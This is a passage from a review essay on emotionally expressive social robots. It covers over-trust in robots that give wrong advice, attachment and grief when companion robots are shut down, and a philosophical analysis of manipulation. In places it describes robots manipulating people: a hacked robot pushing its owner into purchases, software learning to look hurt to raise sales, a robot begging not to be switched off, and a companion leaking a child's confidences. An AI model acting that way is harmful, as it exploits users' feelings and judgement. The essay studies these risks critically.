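After one failure, 90 per cent of the students said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, compared with 63 per cent after two. The apologies therefore did not cancel out the effect of repeated errors. These answers are closer to behaviour than a trust score is, but they are imperfect evidence of reliance. The robot had just asked for a second chance, and agreeing may have seemed the natural way to continue the experiment. Giving a second chance is also reasonable when a failed delivery only means another trip.

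Some participants pointed out that a quick correction is more useful than an apology on a noisy, hurried building site. Naderi and colleagues recommend that a robot reporting a count also supply a photograph, a confidence score and an easy way to check the result. Unlike an apology, these would help a worker tell whether the count was right.

### An attentive robot that gives wrong answers

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a robot's social behaviour can hide its unreliability. The researchers varied a robot dog's competence and attentiveness independently, then measured how often people followed its wrong advice. Eighty students took part, about 20 for each combination.

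In the first task, the student and the robot took turns searching an outdoor area for cubes with symbols that would help decipher a two-word message. A hidden operator controlled the robot. The competent version found useful cubes, while the incompetent one found only one. The attentive version followed the student during the student's turns. It ran and hopped in a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive version stayed where it was and did not react.

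The student and the robot then worked on nine visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one piece missing and four possible answers. The robot stood beside the answer it recommended, and then the student chose. It was right about the three easiest puzzles but wrong about five of the other six. The researchers had told everyone that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes, and they gave no feedback on the answers.

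Students who had searched with a competent robot followed its wrong advice about equally often whether or not it had been attentive. Those who had searched with an incompetent robot followed its wrong advice more often if it had been attentive (p = 0.05). Students followed the attentive but incompetent robot about as often as the competent ones. The interaction between competence and attentiveness was significant (p = 0.035).

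Questionnaire ratings of the robot's reliability and ability showed the same pattern more strongly (p < 0.001 for the interaction). Attentiveness affected these ratings more overall than competence did. The published statistics imply that attentiveness accounted for roughly 31 per cent of the variation not explained by other factors, and competence for roughly 8 per cent (partial eta squared of 0.31 and 0.08). In interviews, 68 per cent of those who had worked with the attentive but incompetent robot expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30 per cent for the inattentive and incompetent one. Some of them compared its errors with their own, and others took its social skills as a sign of sophistication.

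This comes closer to demonstrating over-trust than a trust rating does, because the researchers knew the advice was wrong and recorded what students chose. Three things weaken it:

- The behavioural result is borderline, and a few different answers could have removed it.
- No group solved the puzzles without a robot. Someone with no idea of the answer to a hard puzzle loses little by copying the robot, since a guess would be right only a quarter of the time.
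- The attentive robot may have seemed more capable for a good reason. It danced at useful cubes and shook its head at useless ones, so it appeared able to read the symbols. Students could reasonably have taken this as evidence of competence, even though the robot was poor at finding cubes itself.

An experimenter could deal with the last of these by having the robot follow the student and look interested, but react the same way to right and wrong cubes. If students still followed its wrong advice more often, attention alone would be responsible. The robot's dance and drooping head also make it impossible to tell how much of the effect came from emotion and how much from keeping the student company.

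### Looking certain and looking unsure

In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 Swedish school students, with an average age of nearly 18, work through eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits with a Furhat robot. For each question, students first answered alone, then heard the robot's view and four arguments for it, and then gave a final answer. The robot argued for the right answer to six questions and the wrong answer to two.

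This design records all three things needed to identify over-trust. The percentages below follow from the published counts.

| | Robot right (240 answers) | Robot wrong (80 answers) | All 320 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's first answer correct | 61% | 56% | 60% |
| Student's final answer correct | 95% | 14% | 75% |
| Final answer same as the robot's | 95% | 86% | 93% |

The robot was right 75 per cent of the time, but the students' final answers matched its answers 93 per cent of the time. They did better overall than they had alone, because the robot answered more of the circuit questions correctly than they did. But on the questions the robot got wrong, the students' share of correct answers fell from 56 to 14 per cent.

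Afterwards, the students' average rating of how often the robot had been right was equivalent to 78 per cent, close to the true figure, although the questionnaire may have alerted them that it had made mistakes. But they had difficulty telling which answers were wrong. Students with more experience of language models went along with the wrong answers more often than those with less (p = 0.038), but the researchers compared about two dozen characteristics, so this may be chance.

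A robot that looked unsure when it was likely to be wrong might help with this difficulty. González-Oliveras and colleagues varied how certain the robot seemed on four of the questions. To seem certain, it smiled openly, raised its eyebrows, nodded and spoke faster. To seem uncertain, it paused, spoke more slowly, tilted its head, pursed its lips and said things like "I might be wrong". In an online check, 59 people watched short clips and rated how certain the robot seemed on a 7-point scale. The average rating was 2.9 for the uncertain version, 4.5 for the neutral one and 5.5 for the certain one.

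Students who at first disagreed with the robot switched to its answer in 17 of 18 cases (94.4 per cent) when it seemed certain, 19 of 23 (82.6 per cent) when it seemed neutral and 10 of 14 (71.4 per cent) when it seemed uncertain. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between certain and uncertain, from a model that adjusts for question difficulty and student ability. But the samples are small, and an exact test of the same comparison on the raw counts gives a p-value of about 0.14, so the result depends heavily on the adjustments.

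Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that looking unsure improves people's judgement. The robot was right on all four of these questions, so the students who resisted the uncertain robot were resisting correct answers. On the two questions where it was wrong, it always seemed neutral. The experiment suggests that people take a robot's apparent doubt into account, and an honest display of doubt could help them only if they did.

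Van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues, in *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, tested displays that did carry information about errors. In two experiments, some participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance, and others did not. The idea was that someone who recognises the warning can step in before the mistake. The researchers concluded that such warnings improve the interaction. This supports the view that a display that accurately signals errors can help, although a learned warning gesture need not express any emotion.

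A warning before a mistake gives the user a chance to check. In the omelette and building-site experiments, the sad faces appeared after the mistake, when everyone could already see the egg on the floor or the missing block. They could show that the robot had registered the error, but not help anyone avoid it.

Designers also have to decide how a robot should show uncertainty. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) reviews ways of conveying it through movement and finds that researchers have mostly studied hesitation. Most methods convey uncertainty as present or absent, as a single probability or as one gesture suited to a particular situation. They seldom distinguish a robot that is curious and seeking more information from one that is afraid or has given up. A user might sensibly wait for the curious robot and take over from the one that has given up.

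### An experiment to separate the two views

An experimenter could test both views at once by changing one thing about the circuit experiment: the robot would vary how certain it seemed on wrong answers as well as right ones. Each student would again answer alone first. The robot would be right about 60 per cent of the time, and each student would meet one of three versions:

- A neutral robot, whose face and voice stay the same throughout.
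- A robot that is equally warm and lively whether it is right or wrong.
- A robot that usually looks confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong.

The robot would make its arguments in the same words in every version, and only its face and tone of voice would change. The invented figures below use the formula for the user's accuracy to show what the results might look like if both views were correct.

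| Robot's display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| Warm regardless of accuracy | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| Confident when right, doubtful when wrong | 90% | 40% | 78% |

If expression hides unreliability, students should accept more wrong answers from the warm robot than from the neutral one. If honest displays help, the share of right answers students accept should exceed the share of wrong answers they accept by the most with the robot whose confidence matches its accuracy. A trust questionnaire could fail to distinguish the two expressive robots, because students might rate both highly.

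A fourth version could show doubt as often as the honest robot, but at random. If students did equally well with both, the honest robot's doubt would help only by making people more careful in general. If they did worse with the random version, they must have been using the honest robot's doubt to decide which answers to reject.

Honest expressions of doubt work only if the robot can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. In an experiment, the researchers know the right answers and can program the robot to show doubt when its answer is wrong. Outside the laboratory, the robot must estimate its own reliability, and if it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, an expressive face will make that answer more convincing.

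## Attachment and emotional reliance over weeks and months

In most of the experiments so far, people spent a few minutes with a robot they had never met. Someone who buys a robot may live with it for years and come to depend on it for comfort or company. Short experiments reveal little about that kind of dependence, partly because people react differently to a robot while it is new.

### The novelty effect

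The novelty effect is the extra interest people take in a robot because it is unfamiliar. *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial in which a robot called Robovie spent two weeks with pupils at a Japanese elementary school. Most of the children lost interest after the first week. In a later trial, Robovie told children about itself and seemed to develop over time, and the children stayed interested beyond the second week, with only a slight decline.

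A simple model shows why one session isn't enough. Suppose a person's engagement in session $t$ is

$$E_t = L + N q^{\,t-1}$$

where $L$ is lasting interest, $N$ is the boost from novelty in the first session and $q$ is the share of that boost that survives from one session to the next. Take two invented robots, one with $L = 3$ and $N = 4$, the other with $L = 5$ and $N = 2$. Both score 7 in the first session. If half the novelty wears off each time, they score 3.3 and 5.1 by the fifth. An experiment with a single session measures only the sum of $L$ and $N$, so it would rate the two robots as equally engaging.

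A single session can't rule out dependence, which takes time to develop and may become visible only when the person loses access to the robot. Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) note in *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* that there is little evidence on whether robots can support people's well-being once the novelty has worn off.

### Attachment, habit and reliance

Researchers often use "attachment" to mean any fondness for a robot. In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) want to restrict the term to its meaning in developmental psychology. In this sense, a person is attached to a particular figure if they seek it out for comfort when distressed (a safe haven), explore more confidently because it is there (a secure base) and suffer when separated from it against their will.

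Khan and Blagrove also define a less demanding tie, the affective social bond. To establish one, researchers must show that a person prefers this particular robot to a suitable alternative, and that its presence measurably changes the person's emotional and bodily state. Time spent together isn't enough, since even infants don't reliably form their first attachment to the person who provides most of their care. Khan and Blagrove agree with an earlier review that no current relationship between a person and a robot qualifies as an attachment. But few researchers have run the tests that could reveal one, so this conclusion mostly reflects how little evidence there is.

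Habitual use is use out of routine, such as asking a robot about the weather every morning. Emotional reliance means depending on a robot for comfort or company, which is separate from relying on its advice. Neither is harmful in itself, and people rely on pets and friends in the same way. Emotional reliance does harm if it leads to:

- serious distress when the robot breaks or its maker withdraws it;
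- withdrawal from other people;
- worse decisions. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) gives the example of a robot that claims to love its owner and then asks the owner to buy it some brothers and sisters.

It is especially hard to establish that companion robots cause social withdrawal. If heavy users of a robot saw few friends, the robot might have replaced time with friends, or people who already saw few friends might have been more likely to use it.

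### Four sessions with a robot dog

Moshkina (2011), in *An Integrative Framework of Time-Varying Affective Robotic Behavior*, invited 20 people to four sessions with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, so that some of the novelty could wear off. The sessions lasted 20 to 60 minutes and were three to seven days apart. Participants taught the dog commands such as kicking a pink ball and chasing off an "intruder" robot. The dog displayed joy, interest, anger and fear with its ears, tail, gait and a red light for half of the participants, and carried out the same commands without these displays for the rest.

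This is one of the few repeated-session studies to vary a robot's expressiveness, and it found no significant effect on attachment or enjoyment. It measured attachment with a single statement, "With every session, I was getting more attached to the dog", which falls far short of Khan and Blagrove's criteria. The result is also weak evidence that expressiveness makes no difference, because with ten people per group, Moshkina had only about an even chance of detecting a large effect ($d = 0.8$). Half of the people with the plain dog thought it showed emotions, compared with eight out of ten with the emotional dog. Moshkina suspects that AIBO's toy-like body made it seem playful whatever it did.

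People who thought the dog had a personality also reported growing more attached to it (a correlation of 0.66). Seeing a personality in a robot may make people fonder of it, but people who are fond of a robot may also be more likely to see one.

The emotional dog had one apparent benefit, which was that people who played with it reported less negative mood, averaging 12.1 compared with 13.9 for the plain dog. The p-value was 0.048 in a one-sided test, but the usual two-sided test would give about 0.10. The emotional dog's gait also made it better at kicking the ball, so its owners may just have been less frustrated.

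Moshkina let people keep playing with the dog after they finished the set tasks, because the extra time would show how much they wanted to be with it. This is a better measure of engagement than a rating. But the times varied so widely among the 12 people whose videos she coded that she did not analyze them further.

### Five weeks of chess

Leite and colleagues studied 16 children aged 8 and 9 at a Portuguese school. Once a week for five weeks, each child played chess for about 20 minutes against iCat, a desktop robot with a movable, cat-like face. The robot used the child's face and the state of the game to estimate whether the child felt good or bad, and responded with a matching expression. If a child seemed unhappy, it offered encouragement or advice, or deliberately played a bad move. It also greeted children by name and remembered who had won last time.

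The children rated the robot about as engaging, helpful and socially present in the fifth week as in the first. Leite and colleagues contrast this with their earlier study, in which some ratings of iCat's social presence fell over five sessions. They credit the robot's empathy with the improvement.

The new study did not vary expressiveness, because every child met the same robot. Comparing it with the earlier study doesn't isolate expressiveness either, because the earlier iCat also showed emotions, though these were about its own position in the game. The new robot differed in responding to the child's feelings, remembering past games and offering support, and any of these could have kept the ratings up. With only 16 children, the study could also have missed a moderate decline. Adults fetched the children at a set time each week, so the study doesn't show that the children would have chosen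 to keep playing at home.

In the last week, the children also rated iCat's support from 0 to 3. All 16 gave the top score to "I can count on iCat". The average for this statement was 2.5 when 416 American children, with an average age of 13, rated their friends and classmates on the same questionnaire. These scores don't show that iCat is more dependable than a friend, because the groups differed in age and country, and Leite and colleagues warn that children tend to give answers that please adults. One child said that iCat could help "when I was feeling sad". This is close to the idea of a safe haven, but the child was describing a wish and had not turned to the robot for comfort.

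Leite and colleagues describe a study in which about 100 people used an exercise programme every day with an animated coach called Laura. Laura showed empathy and other relationship-building behaviour to one group but not to a comparison group. After four weeks, the first group liked, trusted and respected Laura more, and were keener to continue. The separate effect of empathy is unknown because it was combined with other social behaviour.

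Children's feelings about a robot may not build on one another in a simple way. In *Robots as social companions?*, Kühne, de Jong and Barco (2025) questioned 400 children aged 8 and 9 in five rounds. They found no consistent relationship over time between seeing a robot as a companion and feeling that it was socially present.

### Confiding in a robot

Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, asked whether talking regularly to a robot could help people who care for a sick or disabled relative or friend. Thirty-four carers in Britain spoke to a Pepper robot over Zoom twice a week for five weeks. In each five-to-ten-minute chat, Pepper asked three questions about everyday subjects such as work, money or health. A hidden experimenter chose its words from a script.

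The table shows how the carers' answers and ratings changed, based on the trends the researchers fitted to all ten sessions.

| | First session | Tenth session |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 52 | 111 |
| Seconds per answer | 20 | 45 |
| How much carers felt they disclosed (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| How comforting they found Pepper's replies (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Loneliness (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 2.8 |

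All five changes were statistically significant. Carers' moods also improved slightly after the chats, and they reported less stress than before the study, although their stress was lowest halfway through. The burden they felt from caring did not change (p = 0.73).

Carers' answers more than doubled in length, but their own ratings of how much they disclosed rose by only half a point. Some of the extra talking may reflect practice at being interviewed rather than greater openness.

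None of these benefits can be credited to emotional expression, because Pepper has a rigid face and every carer met the same version of the robot. The study also had no control group, so the benefits may not have come from the robot. Laban and colleagues point out that putting feelings into words can make them less intense even if the listener gives no useful response. A carer who kept a diary or spoke to an answering machine for five weeks might have benefited as much. However, Laban and colleagues cite two studies in which people in a bad mood benefited more from talking to a robot than from writing in a journal or on social media.

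Of the 38 carers who began the sessions, 34 finished. This low drop-out is not evidence of attachment either, because the carers earned £3 a session and another £20 for completing all ten.

The 2023 study by Laban, Kappas and colleagues used the same schedule with members of the general public, who also talked more and felt less lonely over time. This makes the pattern more credible but doesn't show what caused it. The earlier study compared two ways of framing the questions and did not vary Pepper's expressiveness.

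### When a company switches the robot off

Many home robots depend on their maker's servers, so an owner can lose one overnight even though nothing has broken. When the company behind Jibo, a home robot, turned off the robot's online services, Jibo performed a last dance and told owners, "I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together".

The best-documented case is Moxie, a robot about a foot tall with large, expressive eyes, which Embodied sold to help children develop social and emotional skills. According to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*, Moxie cost $799, and Embodied announced that the robot would go offline four years after its release because of the company's financial trouble. The news site Aftermath, which broke the story, described videos of children and adults crying and asking Moxie what would happen next. Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the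 closure. In a video described in CCCB Lab's *Technogrief*, a father tells his daughter that the company has run out of money and that she should play with the robot as much as she can.

These children's distress looks real, but the videos can't show how common it was. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) searched three social media platforms for videos about Moxie's shutdown and found only 11 relevant ones, although they say the robot reached tens of thousands of American families. Parents whose children weren't upset had little reason to film them. The videos also don't show how the children felt a month later.

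Yang and colleagues edited four of the most relevant clips, all showing distressed children, into a four-minute film and showed it to 72 American adults. The viewers most often held the company responsible, but many also blamed parents, developers, marketers or the government. They were almost evenly divided on whether someone should have to keep such a robot running. The survey measured public opinion after an upsetting film and provides little evidence about the families themselves.

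Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed Embodied's announcements and owners' reactions online. They conclude that the company had no structured plan for ending the child's relationship with the robot, which left parents to handle the child's feelings, the explanations and the technical problems. Embodied offered a project called OpenMoxie as a remedy, but Yang and colleagues say it came at the last minute and required too much technical skill.

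A robot's emotional display might make losing it more painful, particularly if it says goodbye. One of Yang's participants complained that Moxie seemed "coded to more or less simulate death". But people also mourned the Mars rover Opportunity, which had no expressive face and almost none of them had ever seen in person. People can grieve for companions that have no body, too. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of discussions in five online communities, found that users' reactions to losing an AI companion depended on whether they thought the loss was final and whom they held responsible.

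Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study in which 18 of 19 families kept a reading robot after their children had outgrown it, and continued to charge and display it. This suggests affection but not necessarily dependence, since families keep old teddy bears too.

### Comparing the benefits with the harms

The lack of a control group weakens both the evidence that robots relieve loneliness and the evidence that they cause harm. The evidence for benefits is somewhat better, because Laban's team measured loneliness repeatedly in a known group of people and found a similar decline in two samples. The evidence of distress comes mainly from videos that owners chose to post. The cause of the distress is clearer, though, since the children in the videos were crying about the robot's closure, whereas carers could have felt less lonely for many reasons.

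The two kinds of evidence also come from different uses of robots. Ten short, scheduled conversations are unlikely to create the reliance that might develop with a robot in a child's bedroom. A child may also be heartbroken to lose a robot and still have benefited from having it, as with a pet.

There is even less evidence on whether people withdraw from others. Laban's team did not measure whether carers saw friends less often or missed Pepper afterwards. In *Social Robots as Social Proxies for Fostering Connection and Empathy Towards Humanity*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed Jibo robots in people's homes for two weeks. The robot listened to each person's story and replied with a similar one, presented either as its own or as another person's. In interviews, participants described feeling connected to the people behind the stories. A robot can therefore direct attention towards other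 people, at least over two weeks. But every participant had a robot, and the researchers varied whose story the robot said it was telling rather than how expressive it was.

A trial of emotional reliance would randomly assign households to an expressive robot, a plain version of it or no robot, and follow them for several months. Participants would record their mood and the time they spent with other people. The researchers would then take the robots away for an agreed week. If expressiveness increases reliance, people should miss the expressive robot more than the plain one. Offering some participants an identical replacement would show whether they missed that particular robot or just having one.

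Such a trial would need far more people than the studies above, partly because some would leave early. In the Jibo study, 6 of the 46 people dropped out within two weeks. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 74 people per group to keep the 64 required to detect a medium effect, and more for a trial lasting months.

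## When a robot's emotional display is manipulation

People may be easier to influence through a robot they are fond of. In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, Scheutz imagines a hacker who takes control of a household robot and has it talk its owner into buying products. Guilt or empathy might stop a friend from doing this, but the robot has neither. Scheutz calls the bond unidirectional because only the person feels anything, and he argues that people's emotional responses evolved in relationships where the feelings went both ways. In *Examining attachment to robots*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, including Scheutz, (2022) count deception and subconscious influence among the more severe risks of attachment.

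The hacker is clearly cheating the owner. It is harder to say what, if anything, is wrong when a robot works as its maker intended and its sad face changes what someone does.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Rational persuasion works by giving reasons, as when a robot tells someone that a pill lowers the risk of a stroke. Deception means causing a false belief, and lying is one way to do it. The traditional definition of lying, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), requires a statement, so a fake smile isn't a lie. A robot's sad face isn't a lie under this definition either, but it may still deceive.

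Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. Sorell and Draper say it does, so on their view the makers of Paro, a furry robot seal for older people, deceive nobody unless they intend people to mistake it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception can be unintentional. They point to people with dementia who believe that a toy doll is a real baby and give up their bed for it, although the toymaker didn't intend this. On their view, a robot deceives anyone who believes it has feelings.

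Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, proposes a narrower definition. A robot deceives if it uses a signal in a way that breaks the usual expectations about that signal, and if this serves some further purpose, either the robot's own or somebody else's. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might exaggerate an illness to sell unnecessary treatment.
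- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or feeling that the robot lacks. Critics of emotional robots usually have this kind in mind.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity that the robot has, as when it turns its eyes away while recording through a hidden camera.

Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers usually contrast it with both rational persuasion and coercion, but they don't agree on what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, each of which fits some robots better than others:

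- Bypassing reason. In one version, from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, manipulation is influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A storytelling robot that rests its gaze on the option it favours would qualify if listeners didn't notice. But guilt trips and nagging are obvious to everyone, and most people still call them manipulative.
- Trickery. For Noggle, writing in 1996, a manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, a misplaced focus or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. A robot that whimpers until its owner feels guilty about something harmless would qualify. Peer pressure is a problem for this account because it needn't involve any mistake.
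- Pressure. The manipulator makes refusal unpleasant without making it impossible, as a robot could by sulking. Most philosophers who describe manipulation in this way claim only that some of it works like this.

All three bypass or exploit a person's judgement, which is a usable but vague definition of manipulation. Manipulation and deception overlap, but either can occur alone. A robot that looks delighted by a child's drawing may deceive the child without steering them towards anything. If a robot keeps begging after someone has said no, it pressures them even if they know it feels nothing.

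### The argument and its weak points

The case against emotional displays has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The robot displays an emotional state that it doesn't have.
2. People respond as if it had that state.
3. Someone steers their response towards a goal.
4. The response bypasses their judgement.
5. The display therefore manipulates them.

Danaher rejects the first premise. We can't look inside other people's minds, so we judge their feelings by their behaviour, and he argues that we should judge robots the same way. If a robot behaves affectionately, consistently enough and in enough different ways, its owner has good grounds for believing in its affection, whatever the robot is made of. Danaher calls this view ethical behaviourism. It concerns what counts as evidence of feelings and leaves open what robots really feel.

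His view does little to defend the emotional displays used in actual experiments. The robot Emys, for example, looked sad at any pledge below a fixed sum. Anyone who tried several amounts would soon find the threshold, and little else in the robot's behaviour would suggest that it minded a low pledge.

A better objection to the first premise is that a display can be accurate without any feeling behind it. Kismet looked fearful shortly before it turned away, so people could tell from its face what it was about to do. Danaher describes a similar view from Damiano and Dumouchel, who argue that emotional cues serve to coordinate behaviour and that we should judge them by how well they do so. A missing feeling therefore matters only if the display misleads someone about something relevant to their decision, and the premise should be narrowed to those cases.

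In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Coeckelbergh defends emotional displays against the charge of deception, which he divides into three claims: that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions are unreal, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it isn't. He rejects the first because robots have no intentions and their designers usually just want people to accept the robots. He grants that a robot's emotions are artificial, but points out that people happily respond to characters in films and games. The third claim, he argues, assumes a sharp distinction between what a thing is and how it appears, which some philosophers reject. He adds that it is paternalistic to tell a contented user that the relationship is an illusion.

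The comparison with films leaves out an important difference, since a film character doesn't ask viewers for money while they are crying. But Coeckelbergh doesn't defend every display. He suggests robots' emotional responses should be appropriate to the social situation rather than authentic. He also advises designers who want people's trust to avoid displays that people would currently see as deceptive, and notes that a friendly appearance is often enough.

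The second premise is open to challenge because many users know that the robot feels nothing. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares such technology to stage magic, and Sharkey and Sharkey accept that an audience can enjoy a trick while knowing it is a trick. Some experiments are consistent with this. In the ultimatum game, most of the students who saw the robot's changing face realised they were playing against a computer program, but as a group they were still more generous. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Machines*, likewise note that fully aware users can form deep attachments to AI systems.

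This weakens the charge of deception but may strengthen the charge of manipulation. If people help a robot because they think it is suffering, telling them the truth should solve the problem, but that won't help if a sad face also works on people who already know the truth. The face then looks more manipulative. Even so, people don't always act on what they feel, and most of those who heard a NAO robot beg to stay on still tried to switch it off.

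The third premise raises the question of whose motives the robot's signals serve. Danaher calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man woos a woman with letters written by another. The signals may serve the user's own motives, as when someone asks a robot to keep them exercising. A good goal doesn't rule out manipulation, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. Many people would forgive him but still think it better if he had found another way. It matters more whether the user agreed to the method as well as the goal, as people do when they hire a strict trainer.

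A robot's software can try out many emotional displays and keep whichever works best, so it can influence people in ways nobody planned. If a company rewarded the software for sales, the robot might learn to look hurt whenever a customer hesitates. Klenk's account, which defines manipulation partly by a lack of care about how an influence works, fits this case better than some philosophers' view that manipulation must be intended. The company chose the reward and could have checked what the software learned.

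The fourth premise is the weakest, because emotions often help people judge well. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs aren't obviously manipulative, even if smokers learn nothing new from them. When a robot guide crouched as if afraid at a mock disaster site, it gave visitors a reason to look for danger. The same crouch would be manipulative if the guide used it to hurry visitors into a gift shop. The robot feels nothing in either case, so the difference is whether there is anything to fear.

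Experiments can't easily settle whether a display bypasses people's judgement, since most measure only whether it changed their behaviour. Researchers could test this by explaining the display's design to participants afterwards and letting them choose again in private. If most kept their original choice, the display probably hadn't bypassed their judgement.

A narrower version of the argument holds despite these objections. A display is manipulative if it meets two conditions. First, it changes what people do by hiding the influence, producing a feeling the situation doesn't warrant, or making refusal unpleasant. Second, the people responsible either intended this or took no care to avoid it.

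### When manipulation is wrong

Most philosophers treat manipulation as wrong unless something excuses or outweighs it, such as saving a life. Cohen disagrees, arguing that manipulation isn't typically bad, because small manipulations that put people at ease make social life run smoothly. A receptionist robot's smile might count as manipulation under such a broad definition, but people don't need protection from it.

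Sharkey and Sharkey consider deception wrong when it harms individuals or society, whatever anyone intended, whereas Sorell and Draper consider it wrong only when the deceiver is using someone for their own ends. Sharkey and Sharkey's test suits robots better, since a well-meaning company can do a lot of damage. But harm alone doesn't explain why tricking people for their own good still seems objectionable.

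Danaher raises another concern about robots sold as friends. He argues that friendship brings duties of loyalty, so a companion robot that secretly works against its owner betrays them, while a vending machine that does so merely breaks a contract. By this standard, a companion that passes a child's confidences to an advertiser is worse than one that looks sad without feeling sad. Many people would deny that a robot can be a friend, but Danaher suggests that they could reach a similar conclusion by extending to the robot's maker the duties of loyalty that lawyers and trustees already owe.

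### Three cases

The three accounts of manipulation give different results for a robot that seeks a donation, one that reminds people about medicine and one that advertises:

| Display | Hidden influence | Unwarranted feeling | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sad face after someone refuses to donate | No | Yes, if they feel guilty about a reasonable refusal | Yes, especially if the robot asks again |
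| A worried face about missed medicine | No | Not if the worry matches the risk | Some, if it continues |
| An expressive story that promotes a product | Yes, if listeners don't know it is an advert | Possibly | Little |

The sad fundraiser resembles a person who sulks to get their way. Timing matters, because a display can't change a decision that is already final. Emys reacted only after a student had pledged, so its sadness couldn't have raised that pledge, though it might have raised the next one. The reason for the display matters too. If a robot needs money for a repair, the need is genuine even though the sadness isn't, and the robot could state the need without looking sad. Guilt can be appropriate when someone has done wrong, but people are usually free to decline a donation.

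I would call this display manipulative when the robot follows it with another request, but only mildly so if the sum is small and the donor can walk away. Emys's appeal and the wildlife charity's chatbots provide little evidence that it works. Genç and colleagues nevertheless warn that pessimistic chatbots could become manipulative "dark patterns".

The worried care robot is easier to defend. Missing a dose can be dangerous, so concern is fitting, and the robot's expression can show a patient how much the dose matters. This works only if the robot looks more worried about heart medication than about a vitamin pill. If it looks equally anxious about both, the patient learns nothing about the risk and is just made uncomfortable.

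A robot's emotional display can still put pressure on a patient. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise, and they class this as manipulation. Someone might similarly take a tablet to cheer up a robot. That would be bad if the patient had skipped the dose because of side effects and now felt unable to say so. A better design would show brief concern, ask why the patient missed the dose and accept a refusal. If a calm reminder worked just as well, there would be no reason to use the worried face. Separately, concealing any report the robot sends to a doctor or relative would be hidden state deception.

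The storyteller is the best candidate for hidden influence. Reeti's matching facial expressions drew listeners further into its story about an energy bar, which may have left them less inclined to argue. Sympathy for a tired robot is also not a reason to think the snack is good. Only if listeners know they are hearing an advert could defenders of advertising reply that ordinary adverts do the same with puppies and sunsets without fooling the audience.

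An experimenter could tell half of the listeners beforehand that the manufacturer had paid for the story, to test how much knowing this matters. If they took fewer bars than the others, the robot's influence depended partly on concealing the payment. If they took just as many, the story may have pleased them without fooling anyone, or the robot's face may have an effect that disclosure doesn't remove. Most people in the original experiment took a free bar whatever expression they saw, so it provides little evidence about whether the robot could sell them something they would regret buying.

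### Children and people with dementia

The defence that users know the robot feels nothing is much weaker for young children and some people with dementia, who may believe it is suffering and may not recognise a sales pitch. Sharkey and Sharkey add that lonely people are more likely to attribute human qualities to objects, so the loneliest users may also be the easiest to influence.

There is little evidence of lasting harm. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that their worries about children are partly speculative, because it would be unethical to raise babies with robots as an experiment. They cite instead studies of children in Romanian orphanages and Harlow's experiments, in which he left infant monkeys alone with wire or cloth "mothers". Those studies show that severe deprivation does terrible damage. They provide little evidence about a child who has both a robot and attentive parents,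 though they do count against using robots as full-time carers.

The judgment about the sad fundraiser changes most when the donor is a child. Children in the necklace experiment nearly always gave up a bead that made the robot look sad, and a robot could get money from a child in the same way without the child understanding what was happening. Asking children for real money with a sad face would therefore be manipulative even if the robot asked only once. The storyteller would need more than a spoken disclosure of its sponsor, since a five-year-old may not understand what a sponsor is.

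The care robot is harder to judge when the patient has dementia. If someone can no longer weigh up the reasons for taking a tablet, a robot's worried face does little to undermine their judgement, and a gentle display may be kinder than an argument or physical restraint. Coeckelbergh notes that most people accept some deception for the benefit of very young children or people with cognitive impairments. Sparrow holds that everyone has a duty to see the world as it is, but this seems too much to ask of someone whose illness prevents it. Animated pets such as Paro can also improve well-being, according to a trial that Sharkey and Sharkey cite.

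None of this excuses a display that serves a seller or frightens the patient, who may forget the explanation but remain upset. The display has to serve the patient's interests, and someone other than the manufacturer should decide what those are. Family members aren't always impartial either. They may visit less if they believe the robot is meeting a relative's need for company.

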